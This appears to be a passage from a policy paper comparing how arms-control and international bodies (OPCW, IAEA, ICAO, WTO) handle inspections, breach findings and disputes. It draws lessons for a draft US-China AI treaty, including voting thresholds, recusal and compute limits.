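The chemical rule would also let through some unjustified requests. An unjustified inspection would disrupt the accused for a few days and might expose some secrets, though managed access can limit that exposure. Blocking a justified request could leave a weapons plant running. AI inspections could do more harm, because the secrets in a data centre may be worth billions and are easy to copy. That risk is a good reason to set strict rules on what inspectors may see and take away, but it is a weak reason to let the suspect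 refuse an inspection.

### Why nobody has demanded a chemical challenge inspection

No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the chemical treaty took effect in 1997, but the secretariat still prepares for one. The OPCW's *Report of the 109th Session of the Executive Council* (2025) records that the council considered a paper on the secretariat's readiness that July.

In two cases, members raised suspicions about another state but did not go on to demand an inspection. At the same meeting, the council dealt with requests from Mauritania, Chad and Benin for clarification from Sudan, whose army the United States had accused of using chemical weapons. The three states used a milder procedure that gives the accused state ten days to reply. The council noted Sudan's reply and kept the matter on its agenda. In October 2021, 45 members put questions to Russia about the poisoning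 of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and Russia responded with questions of its own.

The council's voting rule cannot be the obstacle, because it favours the accuser so heavily. The accuser's own calculation is a better explanation. It has to name a state in public, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim to be innocent. Suppose a successful inspection would help the accuser as much as an empty-handed one would hurt it. It should then make the request only if it expects the inspectors to find evidence more than half the time. If it is 80% sure that the state is guilty, but five days of cleaning up would leave inspectors only a 60% chance of finding anything at a guilty site, the chance of success is 48%, and it should keep quiet. If faster access raised the 60% to 80%, the chance of success would be 64%. (These figures are invented too.)

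A government that requests an inspection may also fear that the accused state will request one in return. The United States argued for automatic inspections, but its 1998 law implementing the treaty lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, which the treaty does not allow. A government that might have to use that law has a reason not to request the first inspection.

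A further difficulty is that governments may not trust an inspection to find a violation. On 14 April 2018, a week after a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites in Syria. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. OPCW inspectors had already visited one of the sites, the Barzah research centre, in November 2017, under a decision on Syria that the council had adopted in November 2016, and had reported no breach of the treaty. The three governments evidently did not believe this showed that Barzah was clean, and may have expected little from another visit.

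The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, though nobody would be able to see this. It did not deter all cheating, since Syria used chemical weapons after joining the treaty. The longer members leave the procedure unused, the more hostile a first request will look.

A low voting threshold thus makes it hard for the council to block an inspection, but one government must still bear the risk of accusing another. The AI drafts would spread that risk better than the chemical treaty does, because the council can propose an inspection based on the secretariat's own analysis, without a complaint from any member. Yearly quotas would also help. If American and Chinese inspectors visited each other's undeclared buildings several times a year, a visit would no longer amount to an accusation, and a government could check a suspicious site before it was sure enough to risk a diplomatic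 crisis.

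## Deciding that a member has broken the rules

After an inspection, or after a state refuses one, somebody must make three judgements that people often confuse. Establishing the facts means finding out what happened, for instance that sarin killed people in a particular town. Attribution means deciding who did it. A non-compliance finding is a formal decision that a member has broken its obligations. Treaties often give these jobs to different bodies, and some leave one of them unassigned.

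| Regime | Who establishes the facts | Who attributes responsibility | Who declares a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | IAEA inspectors | No separate step; a state answers for the nuclear material it holds | IAEA Board, by simple majority |
| Chemical weapons in Syria | OPCW fact-finding mission | A joint UN-OPCW team until 2017, an OPCW team since 2018 | OPCW members, by two thirds |
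| UN sanctions on North Korea | Expert panel until 2024 | The same panel | Security Council |
| Biological weapons | No standing body | No standing body | In effect, the Security Council |
| AI draft by Scher and colleagues | Secretariat, alongside American and Chinese intelligence | No separate step | Apparently the two council members together |

An accused state can dispute any of the three. Syria's former government disputed attribution by blaming insurgents for chemical attacks. Iran doesn't deny that inspectors have lost track of its enriched uranium, but it disputes who is to blame and what obligations it still has to them.

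### Iran and the IAEA Board

Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the director-general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board calls on the state to remedy the non-compliance and "shall report" it to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

In practice, the director-general of the International Atomic Energy Agency describes a state's failures and leaves the agency's Board of Governors to decide when to call them "non-compliance". In November 2003 the director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had hidden uranium enrichment and other work for years, in breach of its obligations. The Board deplored this but made no formal finding of non-compliance while Britain, France and Germany negotiated with Iran. It made the finding in September 2005, after Iran had restarted work it had suspended for the talks, and reported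 Iran to the Security Council in February 2006.

The Board went through the same two steps again two decades later. On 12 June 2025 it found that Iran's failure since 2019 to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites "constitutes non-compliance" (quoted in Kyabram Free Press). Reporting Iran to the Security Council required a separate resolution, which the Board passed fifteen months later (The Express Tribune, *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*). UN Geneva (2025) gives the vote count for the finding, Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* the count for November 2025, and Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) the count for June 2026.

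| Vote | Decision | For | Against | Abstaining | Support among votes cast | Support among all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Finds non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 | 96% | 63% |
| February 2006 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| June 2025 | Finds non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 54% |
| November 2025 | Demands full cooperation | 19 | 3 | 12 | 86% | 54% |
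| June 2026 | Orders Iran to declare its enriched uranium | 21 | 3 | 10 | 88% | 60% |
| September 2026 | Reports Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% |

In each of the last four resolutions, one or two members did not vote. All six resolutions passed easily because the Board counts only yes and no votes. If the Statute required yes votes from two thirds of all 35 members, or 24 votes, only the February 2006 resolution would have passed, and the September 2026 resolution would have failed by one vote.

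### What a split vote does to a finding

A finding adopted by 19 votes has the same legal standing as one adopted by 27. How other bodies respond depends more on which states voted for it than on how many. Russia and China abstained in September 2005 but voted to report Iran in February 2006. The Security Council then ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work, and imposed sanctions when it refused, according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). In 2025 and 2026 Russia and China voted against every resolution in the table. Either can veto Security Council action, so the Arms Control Association thinks it unlikely. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the referral "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*.

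The gap between finding a breach and reporting it can therefore be useful. In 2005 and 2006, a little over four months was enough to persuade Russia and China. The fifteen months before September 2026 were not enough to persuade them, though other states did shift towards support. The Board's membership changes only once a year, after its September meeting, so the same 35 states took part in the last three votes in the table. Over those votes, support rose by four and abstentions fell by four. Reporting a state is a harsher step than asking it for information, so the rise probably reflects impatience with Iran's refusals.

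However, the vote count is a poor guide to whether a member broke the rules. A government may abstain because it doubts the evidence, trades with the accused, or fears what others will do with the finding. Israel began bombing Iran the day after the June 2025 finding, and the United States joined nine days later. Tehran Times' *IAEA board passes anti-Iran resolution despite objections* reports that Iran's foreign minister reminded Board members of this in 2026 and asked whether others were again using the agency as political cover for attacks. Israel must have prepared its campaign long before the vote, so the finding can hardly have caused it. Still, a state that wants honest inspections but fears they will lead to war has a reason to abstain. A treaty could reduce that fear a little by stating that a non-compliance finding does not authorise force.

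### When inspectors cannot tell

Before the attacks of June 2025, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten nuclear weapons if enriched further. The IAEA told members in 2026 that it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", according to JNS's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran nuclear reporting* (2026). The director-general's report of 13 November 2026, which the Iranian news site Tabnak published, states that the agency cannot verify that Iran has not diverted nuclear material. Tabnak points out that this does not prove Iran has diverted any.

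The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement lets the Board report a state when the agency is "not able to verify" that no diversion has occurred. This rule puts the burden of proof on the inspected state. If the Board had to prove diversion, a state could protect itself by keeping inspectors out.

Iran replies that the bombing has made safe access "materially impossible". It also complains that the United States can see the inspectors' information and might use it to choose targets, according to ABNA24's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, an account sympathetic to Iran. These objections have some force for a collapsed tunnel but much less for intact buildings. In Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026), the current director-general, Rafael Grossi, says Iran has also withheld access to unattacked facilities other than the Bushehr power plant. A treaty could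 still require an attacked state to report at once what it holds and where, but let physical access wait until the secretariat judges the site safe.

People can also easily lose track of what a state was found to have done. The June 2025 finding against Iran concerned old traces of uranium at undeclared sites, whereas the resolutions since then mostly concern the bombed facilities. Even the Arms Control Association dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal of access after the attacks. A finding should name the obligation, the act and the date, so that the accused state knows what it must do to clear itself.

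Declaring a breach can also make the facts harder to establish. On the day of the November 2025 vote, Iran cancelled an arrangement for resuming inspections that it had signed with the IAEA two months earlier. The Board may have lost little, since inspectors had still not reached the bombed sites. But before a council votes, it should consider what its inspectors can still see.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

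Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013. According to *Sanctioning Syria* (The Trench, 2021), the Syrian government carried out more than 300 chemical attacks between 2014 and 2018, most of them with chlorine. An OPCW fact-finding mission confirmed the use of chemicals but had no mandate to identify the attackers. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the UN-OPCW Joint Investigative Mechanism to identify them. The mechanism blamed Syrian forces for most of the attacks it attributed, and the Islamic State group for others.

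In autumn 2017 the joint team's mandate was about to run out. Russia vetoed a renewal on 24 October, two days before the team blamed Syria for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in November, and the team closed.

Other states then moved the work to the OPCW's Conference, where nobody has a veto. At a special session in June 2018, members voted 82 to 24, with 27 abstaining, to have the secretariat identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. Russia objected that the treaty gave the OPCW no such power and that only the Security Council could assign blame. The majority relied on the Conference's general power to support the treaty's purpose. That seems reasonable, because naming an attacker does not in itself punish anyone.

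In its first report, published in April 2020, the new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks near the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. In July the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and the facilities behind the attacks, by 29 votes, one more than it needed. Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the Conference suspended a member's rights under the treaty for the first time. It voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote, to stand for the council and to hold office.

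Both Conference votes depended on the rule that abstentions don't count. The 2018 resolution won 77% of the votes cast, or 62% if abstentions are included, and the 2021 resolution won 85%, or 64% with abstentions. If the rule had required two thirds of all members present, the OPCW could not have created its team or suspended Syria.

The Trench argues that a majority in every region condemned Syria. That is true if only yes and no votes are counted, but of Africa's 52 members, just 11 voted yes, one voted no, 16 abstained and 24 were absent or had not registered. In the Western group, 28 of 29 voted yes. A government that distrusts the West could fairly say that the 85% overstates how widely the world endorsed the decision.

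Opposition shrank after the team reported. No state moved from yes to no between the two votes. Eight states that had opposed the team's creation, including India, South Africa and Vietnam, abstained on the suspension, and Botswana and the Philippines went from no to yes. The Trench warns that the reasons can't be inferred from the counts. The investigators' detailed report may have made it more embarrassing to vote for Syria.

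The process was slow, with four years between the attacks at Ltamenah and the suspension. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records a fifth report from the team in January 2026, on an attack in October 2016. Bashar al-Assad's government had fallen by the time of the fifth report, and in October 2025 the council had renamed its agenda item to refer to the "Assad-Era" programme. A breach finding applies to a state, which may outlast the people who committed the breach. The suspension was to last until the director-general reported that Syria had done what the council demanded, so the new government had a defined way to end it.

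### Investigators whose mandates run out

The Security Council created a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor sanctions on North Korea and renewed it fourteen times, usually without trouble. In its last years the panel was investigating reports that North Korea was sending arms to Russia for use in Ukraine. On 28 March 2024 thirteen members voted to renew the panel and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal, so the panel stopped work at the end of April.

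The sanctions stayed in force because they have no end date, and lifting them would take a new decision that Russia could not make alone. Russia could still end the monitoring by itself, because the Council had given the panel a mandate of only a year at a time.

The same thing happened over Iran on 17 September 2026. Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend a panel monitoring sanctions on Iran that both countries say are not legally in force. The vote was eleven in favour, two against and two abstaining (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). On 27 October the Council divided by the same numbers over whether to hold a meeting at which Grossi would speak, but the meeting went ahead because adopting an agenda is a procedural decision, which no member can veto.

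Since 2022 the General Assembly has had to meet within ten working days of any veto. Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports that, at the debate on the Iran panel, China blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear deal and on American strikes during negotiations. The debate puts a state's reasons on record but cannot restore the panel.

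Governments can also set up a replacement outside the UN. After Russia ended the North Korea panel, eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed their own monitoring team. Such a team can publish good evidence, but the eleven are all American allies or partners, so their team is less likely to persuade a government that has been abstaining. The National's *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the United States now wants an independent multilateral panel for Iran.

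A state has the most reason to veto a renewal when the investigators are about to report on it or its friends. Still, an end date may persuade a state to accept an investigation in the first place. Russia might never have agreed to the joint team on Syria in 2015 if it had been unable to end the team's work later, and two years of investigation were better than none.

Drafters should therefore choose a permanent mandate if they can get one. If a powerful state insists on an end date, the treaty could let the investigators finish and publish every case they had already opened, or let the plenary renew the mandate if the council could not. The OPCW's attribution team has no end date and was still reporting more than seven years after its creation. Its opponents can vote against its funding each year, but they would need more than a third of the votes to block the funding.

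### Complaints without an inspectorate

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and has no inspectors. A member that suspects another can request a consultative meeting or complain to the Security Council and submit its evidence. The Council may then investigate. The UN Secretary-General can also investigate the alleged use of biological weapons, but not a laboratory suspected of developing them.

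In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to send, and the Soviet Union could have vetoed an investigation by the Security Council. The suspicion therefore remained unresolved until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible.

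In October 2022, after a consultative meeting in Geneva had ended without agreement, Russia made the first formal complaint by any member to the Council. It alleged that the United States was supporting military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories, which the United States and Ukraine denied. Russia proposed that the Council's fifteen members form a commission to investigate. On 2 November Russia and China voted in favour, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and all ten elected members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes and received two, so it would have failed even if no member had a veto.

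The vote suggests that few governments found Russia's evidence convincing. But no neutral inspector had examined the laboratories, so Russia could keep repeating the charge and Ukraine had no inspection report to answer it with. Trusted fact-finders can help a state that is falsely accused, as well as a state whose accusation is true.

An inspectorate does not help if members leave it out of their complaint. In March 2026 five European states asked Russia for clarification under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's council forwarded the request, heard statements from both sides and kept the matter on its agenda. Under that procedure the accused state provides the answer, and the secretariat's inspectors do not have to check it.

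### Findings by staff or by governments

The case for letting technical staff declare a breach is that they have seen the evidence and have no allies to protect. Governments treat some members more leniently than others for similar conduct. In 2004 the IAEA's director-general reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it to 77%. The agency's Board of Governors expressed serious concern but never found South Korea in non-compliance. Leniency was defensible, because South Korea had cooperated with the inspectors and the quantities were trivial. But the Board applied no published standard, so it is hard to tell whether it was lenient for those reasons or out of favouritism.

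The usual objection to giving staff the last word is that they are not independent either. Governments choose the director-general, fund the budget and supply much of the intelligence. Iran accuses Grossi of political bias as readily as it accuses the Board. Staff would also come under more pressure if they had that power, because every powerful government would care much more about who ran the secretariat. And whether a late declaration amounts to a breach is partly a legal and political question, on which a chemist or nuclear engineer has no special authority.

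Those who want governments to make the findings argue that governments will have to act on them. A state that has publicly voted to condemn another may be more willing to accept the cost of sanctions. Governments can also delay a finding when talks are going well, as the Board did with Iran in 2003. But this discretion also lets a guilty state stall or buy votes, and nearly two years of patience did not settle the Iranian case. Governments can also avoid committing themselves by abstaining.

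The two arguments mostly concern different judgements. Staff are better placed to establish facts and attribute responsibility, while governments have the stronger claim to decide what follows. A sensible treaty would therefore have the secretariat publish its findings on facts and responsibility by a fixed deadline, without needing anyone's permission. The council would then vote on the breach. Members could still vote to protect an ally, but the report would already be public, and other governments could act on it whatever the council decided.

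Drafters could make the secretariat's conclusion a formal finding after, say, 30 days unless two thirds of the council reject it. A mistaken report would then be hard to overturn, so the accused member should have time to answer it before the 30 days begin.

### When the accused is half the council

If the two-member council in the draft by Scher and colleagues is responsible for declaring breaches, it cannot rule against either power without that power's agreement. Either power could also block a finding against a friendly country, so a finding would be likely only against a state that neither wanted to defend.

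Simply taking away the accused power's vote doesn't work, because its rival would be the only judge left. The alternatives all have drawbacks:

| Who declares a breach by the United States or China? | Can the accused block it? | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Both powers together | Yes | No finding is ever made |
| The other power alone | No | A rival can condemn at will |
| The secretariat, unless both powers reject its finding | No | The accuser can keep a mistaken finding alive |
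| A panel or plenary of the other signatories | No | The powers may ignore states that had no other role |

Scher and colleagues instead want each party to be able to verify compliance "to their satisfaction". The separate American and Chinese verification efforts would in effect let each power reach its own verdict on the other. This is roughly how the United States and the Soviet Union judged each other's compliance. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, and Washington declared that it broke the treaty limiting missile defences. Moscow said the radar was for tracking spacecraft. Both sides agreed that the radar existed and that the Soviet Union had built it, but they disagreed about its purpose until the Soviet foreign minister admitted the breach in 1989.

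A dispute over a large data centre could easily take the same form, with both governments agreeing that it exists but disagreeing about what it computes. Six years of argument did limited harm in the Soviet case because the radar was never finished, but a forbidden training run could be over in days. The other signatories would also need some basis for deciding which government to believe, especially if one power asked them to join in sanctions.

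The secretariat could provide that basis if neither power could suppress its report, so the draft should exempt the publication of findings from the council members' veto.

Precise rules would leave members less to vote on. The treaty could define certain events as breaches in themselves, such as an unapproved training run above 10²² FLOP, an unregistered chip cluster above the permitted size, or a refusal to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The secretariat would then only have to certify that the event had occurred. The Acheson-Lilienthal plan of 1946 would have had the same advantage, because it proposed international ownership of dangerous nuclear facilities.

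The treaty needs a separate rule for deciding which state is responsible for a violation, because an American company could rent chips in Malaysia and run them from Singapore. If each state were responsible for every computing cluster on its territory, as it is for nuclear material under IAEA safeguards, the secretariat would not need to trace the customer before naming a state. Malaysia might reasonably object that it could not see what the customer was doing. The treaty could let a host state clear itself by shutting the cluster down and handing over its records, after which responsibility would pass to the customer's government.

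## Settling disputes between members

If a company in Singapore runs a forbidden model on rented chips in Malaysia, the two governments might agree on every fact and still disagree about which of them is responsible under the treaty. A council vote on non-compliance is poorly suited to settling that, because it's possible that neither government cheated. Members also quarrel about delayed permits, leaked trade secrets and the cost of mistakes, so a treaty needs some way to resolve ordinary disputes.

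Members can settle disputes in four main ways. In consultation, the disputants talk to each other, often with a deadline for replying. In mediation, an outsider helps them reach an agreement but cannot impose one. In arbitration, they agree in advance to accept the decision of a tribunal formed for that one case, usually with arbitrators each side has helped to choose. In adjudication, a standing court, whose judges already hold office when the dispute begins, makes a ruling.

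| Dispute | Example under an AI treaty | Method that suits it | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the text | Do three rounds of extra training on one model count as one run or three? | Adjudication | The answer should be the same for everyone next time |
| Contested fact | Was a data centre training a model or running one? | Consultation, then a tribunal with technical experts | Lawyers cannot tell from the pleadings |
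| Abuse of a power | Is an inspector withholding permits to hold back a rival's company? | Independent arbitration or adjudication | The body with the power should not judge itself |
| Compensation | Who pays if inspectors stop a lawful run by mistake? | Negotiation or mediation, then arbitration | The disputants can split the difference |

Disputes over compensation are often the easiest to settle. In January 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars for the clean-up and accepted three million in 1981. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects provides for a claims commission, but the two governments did not need one because the satellite's ownership was not in doubt.

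### A commission of two

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited American and Soviet missile defences. The two governments set up a Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance, and their delegates met in private at least twice a year. The commission had no outside members who could outvote either side, so it could settle a dispute only if both agreed.

The United States and the Soviet Union often settled arms control disputes through private talks in the 1970s. The United States suspected the Soviet Union of testing an air-defence radar against ballistic missiles, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty forbade. It raised the matter in 1975, and the activity soon stopped. The Soviet Union complained, under a companion agreement on offensive missiles, that American shelters over missile silos blocked the view of its satellites. The Americans defended the shelters but later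 made them smaller. Private talks made such changes easier because neither government had to admit a breach.

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, which the United States raised in 1983, was too important for the Standing Consultative Commission to settle. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. This one stood hundreds of kilometres inside Siberia and faced across it. But the treaty set no such limit on radars for tracking spacecraft, and the Soviet Union insisted that this was one. It also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The commission could only keep hearing both positions until Moscow conceded in 1989. By then relations had improved, and a new Soviet leadership had less reason to defend the project.

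An independent panel with a few radar engineers could probably have decided the case in months, because the radar's design and the direction it faced both indicated that it was for early warning. But the Soviet government would not concede this in private, so it was unlikely to have let outsiders decide the matter.

A commission also works only if both sides attend. In November 2022 Russia called off a meeting of the equivalent commission under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the commission apparently never met again before the treaty expired in February 2026. The United States and China could still use such a body to clear up honest misunderstandings about chips or code, but other signatories would have no seat on it.

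### The court clauses that nobody has used

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, has fifteen judges and decides disputes only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction. A state can accept in advance by joining a treaty with a clause that sends disputes to the Court. The clause's wording determines whether one side can start a case alone.

Article XVII of the IAEA Statute refers disputes about the Statute to the International Court of Justice if negotiation fails, unless the disputants agree on another method. On its face, this lets one member sue another without the other's further consent. Article XIV of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets disputants go to the Court only "by mutual consent", so an accused state can prevent a case by refusing. With the UN General Assembly's authorisation, the governing organs of the IAEA and the OPCW can also ask the Court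 for an advisory opinion on a legal question, but the opinion is not binding.

No state is known to have brought a case under the dispute clause of either the chemical treaty or the IAEA Statute. The chemical treaty's consent requirement is enough to explain why its clause has gone unused. The IAEA clause is easier to invoke, but it covers little that states would sue over because the Statute mostly concerns how the agency runs. The promise not to build nuclear weapons is in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has no dispute clause.

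States accept inspections under separate safeguards agreements with the agency, and the standard agreement provides for arbitration. The state and the agency each name one arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If either side fails to name one within thirty days, the President of the ICJ can appoint one. The clause excludes disputes over a finding by the Board that the agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, presumably because the drafters did not want a tribunal to delay a report to the Security Council.

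The Court usually takes years to reach a judgment, but it can hear urgent requests for interim measures, temporary orders that protect the parties' rights until it rules. Equatorial Guinea made such a request on 3 July 2025 to stop France from selling a confiscated building in Paris, and the Court held hearings on 15 July, according to CIL's *The ICT Bulletin Issue 2* (2025). Twelve days is fast for a court, but a forbidden training run could finish in two days, well before a hearing on that schedule.

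The Court has also struggled with technical evidence. Its Statute lets it appoint assessors, experts who sit with the judges but do not vote, though it has apparently never done so. In 2010, in a case about pollution from a pulp mill in Uruguay, two judges complained that the Court had weighed scientific evidence without proper expert help.

### When a political council acts as judge

At the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, governments judge disputes between members. Under Article 84 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, a state that has failed to settle a dispute by negotiation can ask ICAO's Council of 36 member states to decide it, whether or not the other side consents. The loser can appeal to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) or to an arbitration tribunal.

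In June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft, and in October Qatar took the dispute to the Council. The four states replied that the dispute was really about Qatar's alleged support for terrorism, and that an aviation body had no power to judge this. In June 2018 the Council rejected their objections by 23 votes to 4, with 6 abstentions, according to Law Insider's *The proceedings Sample Clauses*. Only 33 members took part because three of the four states sat on the Council, and Article 84 bars parties to a dispute from voting on it.

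The four states appealed to the Court. *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* notes that this was only the second such appeal the Court had heard. In July 2020 the Court ruled by fifteen votes to one that the Council could decide the case. It reasoned that a state could not remove a dispute from the Council's jurisdiction just by raising a defence that concerned something else. Any technical treaty needs this principle, because an accused state can nearly always tie its conduct to a wider quarrel.

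The four states had also complained that the Council voted without deliberating or giving reasons. The Court held that this did not matter, since jurisdiction was a question of law and the Council had decided it correctly. The Court's approach would be much less satisfactory for a contested fact, because without reasons nobody can tell whether the members considered the evidence. In a separate declaration, the Russian judge Kirill Gevorgian (2020) observed that each Council member was "likely to have its own political agenda".

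By then the airspace had been closed for three years, and the Court had decided only who could hear the case. The states ended the dispute in January 2021 with a political deal that Kuwait helped mediate, and the Council never ruled on the closure itself.

### The ruling on flight MH17

The Council first decided the substance of a dispute in 2025, in a case Australia and the Netherlands had brought against Russia in March 2022 over Malaysia Airlines flight MH17. A missile shot down the plane over eastern Ukraine on 17 July 2014, killing 298 people. Russia stopped taking part in the case in 2024 and accused the Council's majority of bias, according to Kommersant's *МИД России: Москва будет добиваться отмены решения по рейсу MH17*.

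On 12 May 2025 the Council found that the claim was, in ICAO's words, "well founded in fact and in law". It found that Russia had broken Article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. *ICAO Council* (Government of the Netherlands, 2025) describes the decision as an important step towards establishing the truth. The Council issued its reasons on 30 June.

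Russia says it does not recognise the decision, but on 18 September it appealed to the ICJ. According to AP (2025), it challenged the decision "on all grounds", including jurisdiction, the facts and the procedure. Russia also disputes the standard of proof the Council applied, according to ASIL. Russia filed its main written argument on 29 June 2026 and was still pursuing the case in November, as ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) shows. Under the Chicago Convention, an appeal in a dispute like this suspends the Council's decision until the Court rules, so more than twelve years after the crash, the finding in the families' favour has no legal effect yet.

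Russia's main legal argument relies on Article 89 of the Chicago Convention, which preserves states' "freedom of action" in war. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that an aggressor should not benefit from this exception. He concedes that this would be hard to apply here, because no authoritative body has decided whether Russia was already the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. Many AI treaty disputes would involve national security, so drafters who include a similar exception should specify who decides whether it applies.

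Russia also objects that the Council's members are not independent judges but "merely representatives of ICAO member states", as its foreign ministry's spokeswoman put it, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. This is true, and Gevorgian had said much the same in 2020. Only the formal parties to a dispute are barred from voting, so Malaysia, which held a Council seat, was free to vote even though its airline had lost the plane and it had helped to run the criminal investigation. ICAO's members had also voted Russia off the Council in October 2022, seven months after the case began. Independent judges would have deprived Russia of one of its better arguments, but none of this makes the finding wrong. A Dutch court convicted three men over the crash in 2022, and the European Court of Human Rights held Russia responsible in July 2025.

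### How recusal can leave too few voters

Recusal means that a member with an interest in a dispute takes no part in deciding it. This can make decisions difficult or impossible if the treaty still counts recused members when setting the majority required. An ICAO Council decision needs a majority of all 36 members, or 19 votes, even when some members cannot vote because they are parties to the dispute. With three members excluded, as in the Qatar case, 19 of the remaining 33 must agree, or 58%. With ten excluded, the share rises to 73%, and with eighteen excluded, no decision is possible.

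*Moscow's Diplomatic Moves in Montreal* warns that Russia may test this limit. Russia has brought a case against 37 states over the airspace restrictions and aviation sanctions they imposed after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Those on the Council cannot vote on the case. An accuser could therefore influence who decides a case by choosing whom to sue. A treaty can avoid this by requiring a majority of the members entitled to vote, with a minimum number present.

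At the International Court of Justice (ICJ), a judge may sit in a case involving their own country, and a country with no judge of its nationality on the court can appoint one for that case. Each side then knows that somebody on the bench understands its position. This works because about fifteen other judges can outvote the two, but on a panel of three, the one neutral member would in effect decide the case.

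Appeals on jurisdiction have also delayed cases. In January 2024 Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the ICAO Council because its forces had shot down a Ukrainian airliner four years earlier. The Council gave Iran twelve weeks to file its defence and then three more, according to Iran's application, published by the ICJ (2025). Three days before the extended deadline, Iran objected that the Council had no jurisdiction. The Council rejected the objection, and Iran appealed in April 2025. The Court has since extended the time limits for further written arguments, according to the ICJ's *Appeal relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council under Article 84*. If states could appeal on jurisdiction only after the final ruling, they would gain much less time by objecting, though some would have to defend themselves before a body that turned out to have no jurisdiction.

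### The WTO's empty appeals body

Under the trade rules that preceded the WTO, a losing state could block a ruling against itself, because adoption required consensus. After governments founded the WTO in 1995, a panel's ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it. The loser could appeal to a seven-person Appellate Body, three of whom heard each case, and their ruling took effect under the same rule.

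The founders kept the consensus rule for appointments to the Appellate Body, so a single objection could block one. The United States began to block all appointments in 2017. It complained that the body often missed its 90-day deadline, let members finish cases after their terms had ended and created obligations that governments had never accepted. Several other governments thought some of these complaints were fair. In December 2019 the body was left with one member, whose term ended in November 2020.

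The seats on the WTO's appeals body are apparently still empty, although about 130 WTO members have repeatedly proposed filling them. A panel's ruling cannot take effect during an appeal, so a state that loses can block the ruling by appealing to a body that cannot hear the case. This restores the veto that the 1995 rules took away. The United States appealed in this way after a panel ruled in December 2022 that national security did not justify its steel and aluminium tariffs.

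Panels have kept working because someone outside the dispute can fill empty seats. If the disputants cannot agree on panel members within twenty days, either can ask the WTO's director-general to choose them. As a partial substitute for the appeals body, the EU, China and others agreed in 2020 to send appeals among themselves to arbitration, and Japan and Britain joined later. This does not help members with a case against the United States, which has stayed out.

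### Two judges who may both be disputants

Under the November 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, any party can complain that another has broken the agreement. The accused must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long. If the reply does not settle the matter, the accuser can take it to the Executive Council, which can order extra monitoring, make a state give up chips or call for sanctions.

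The same procedure covers misuse of what the draft calls Protective Actions, which include cyber sabotage and military strikes on AI facilities. Scher and colleagues hope the timetable is fast enough for states to wait for a ruling before they act. But the deadlines apply only to the accused. Because the council has no deadline and must reach consensus, a state that feels threatened could wait indefinitely for its decision.

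The draft has no recusal rule, and adding one would help only in some disputes:

| Complaint | Who decides under the draft | Who would decide with recusal |
|---|---|---|
| China against the United States | Both disputants | Nobody |
| Brazil against the United States | China and the accused | China alone |
| Brazil against India | The United States and China | The United States and China |

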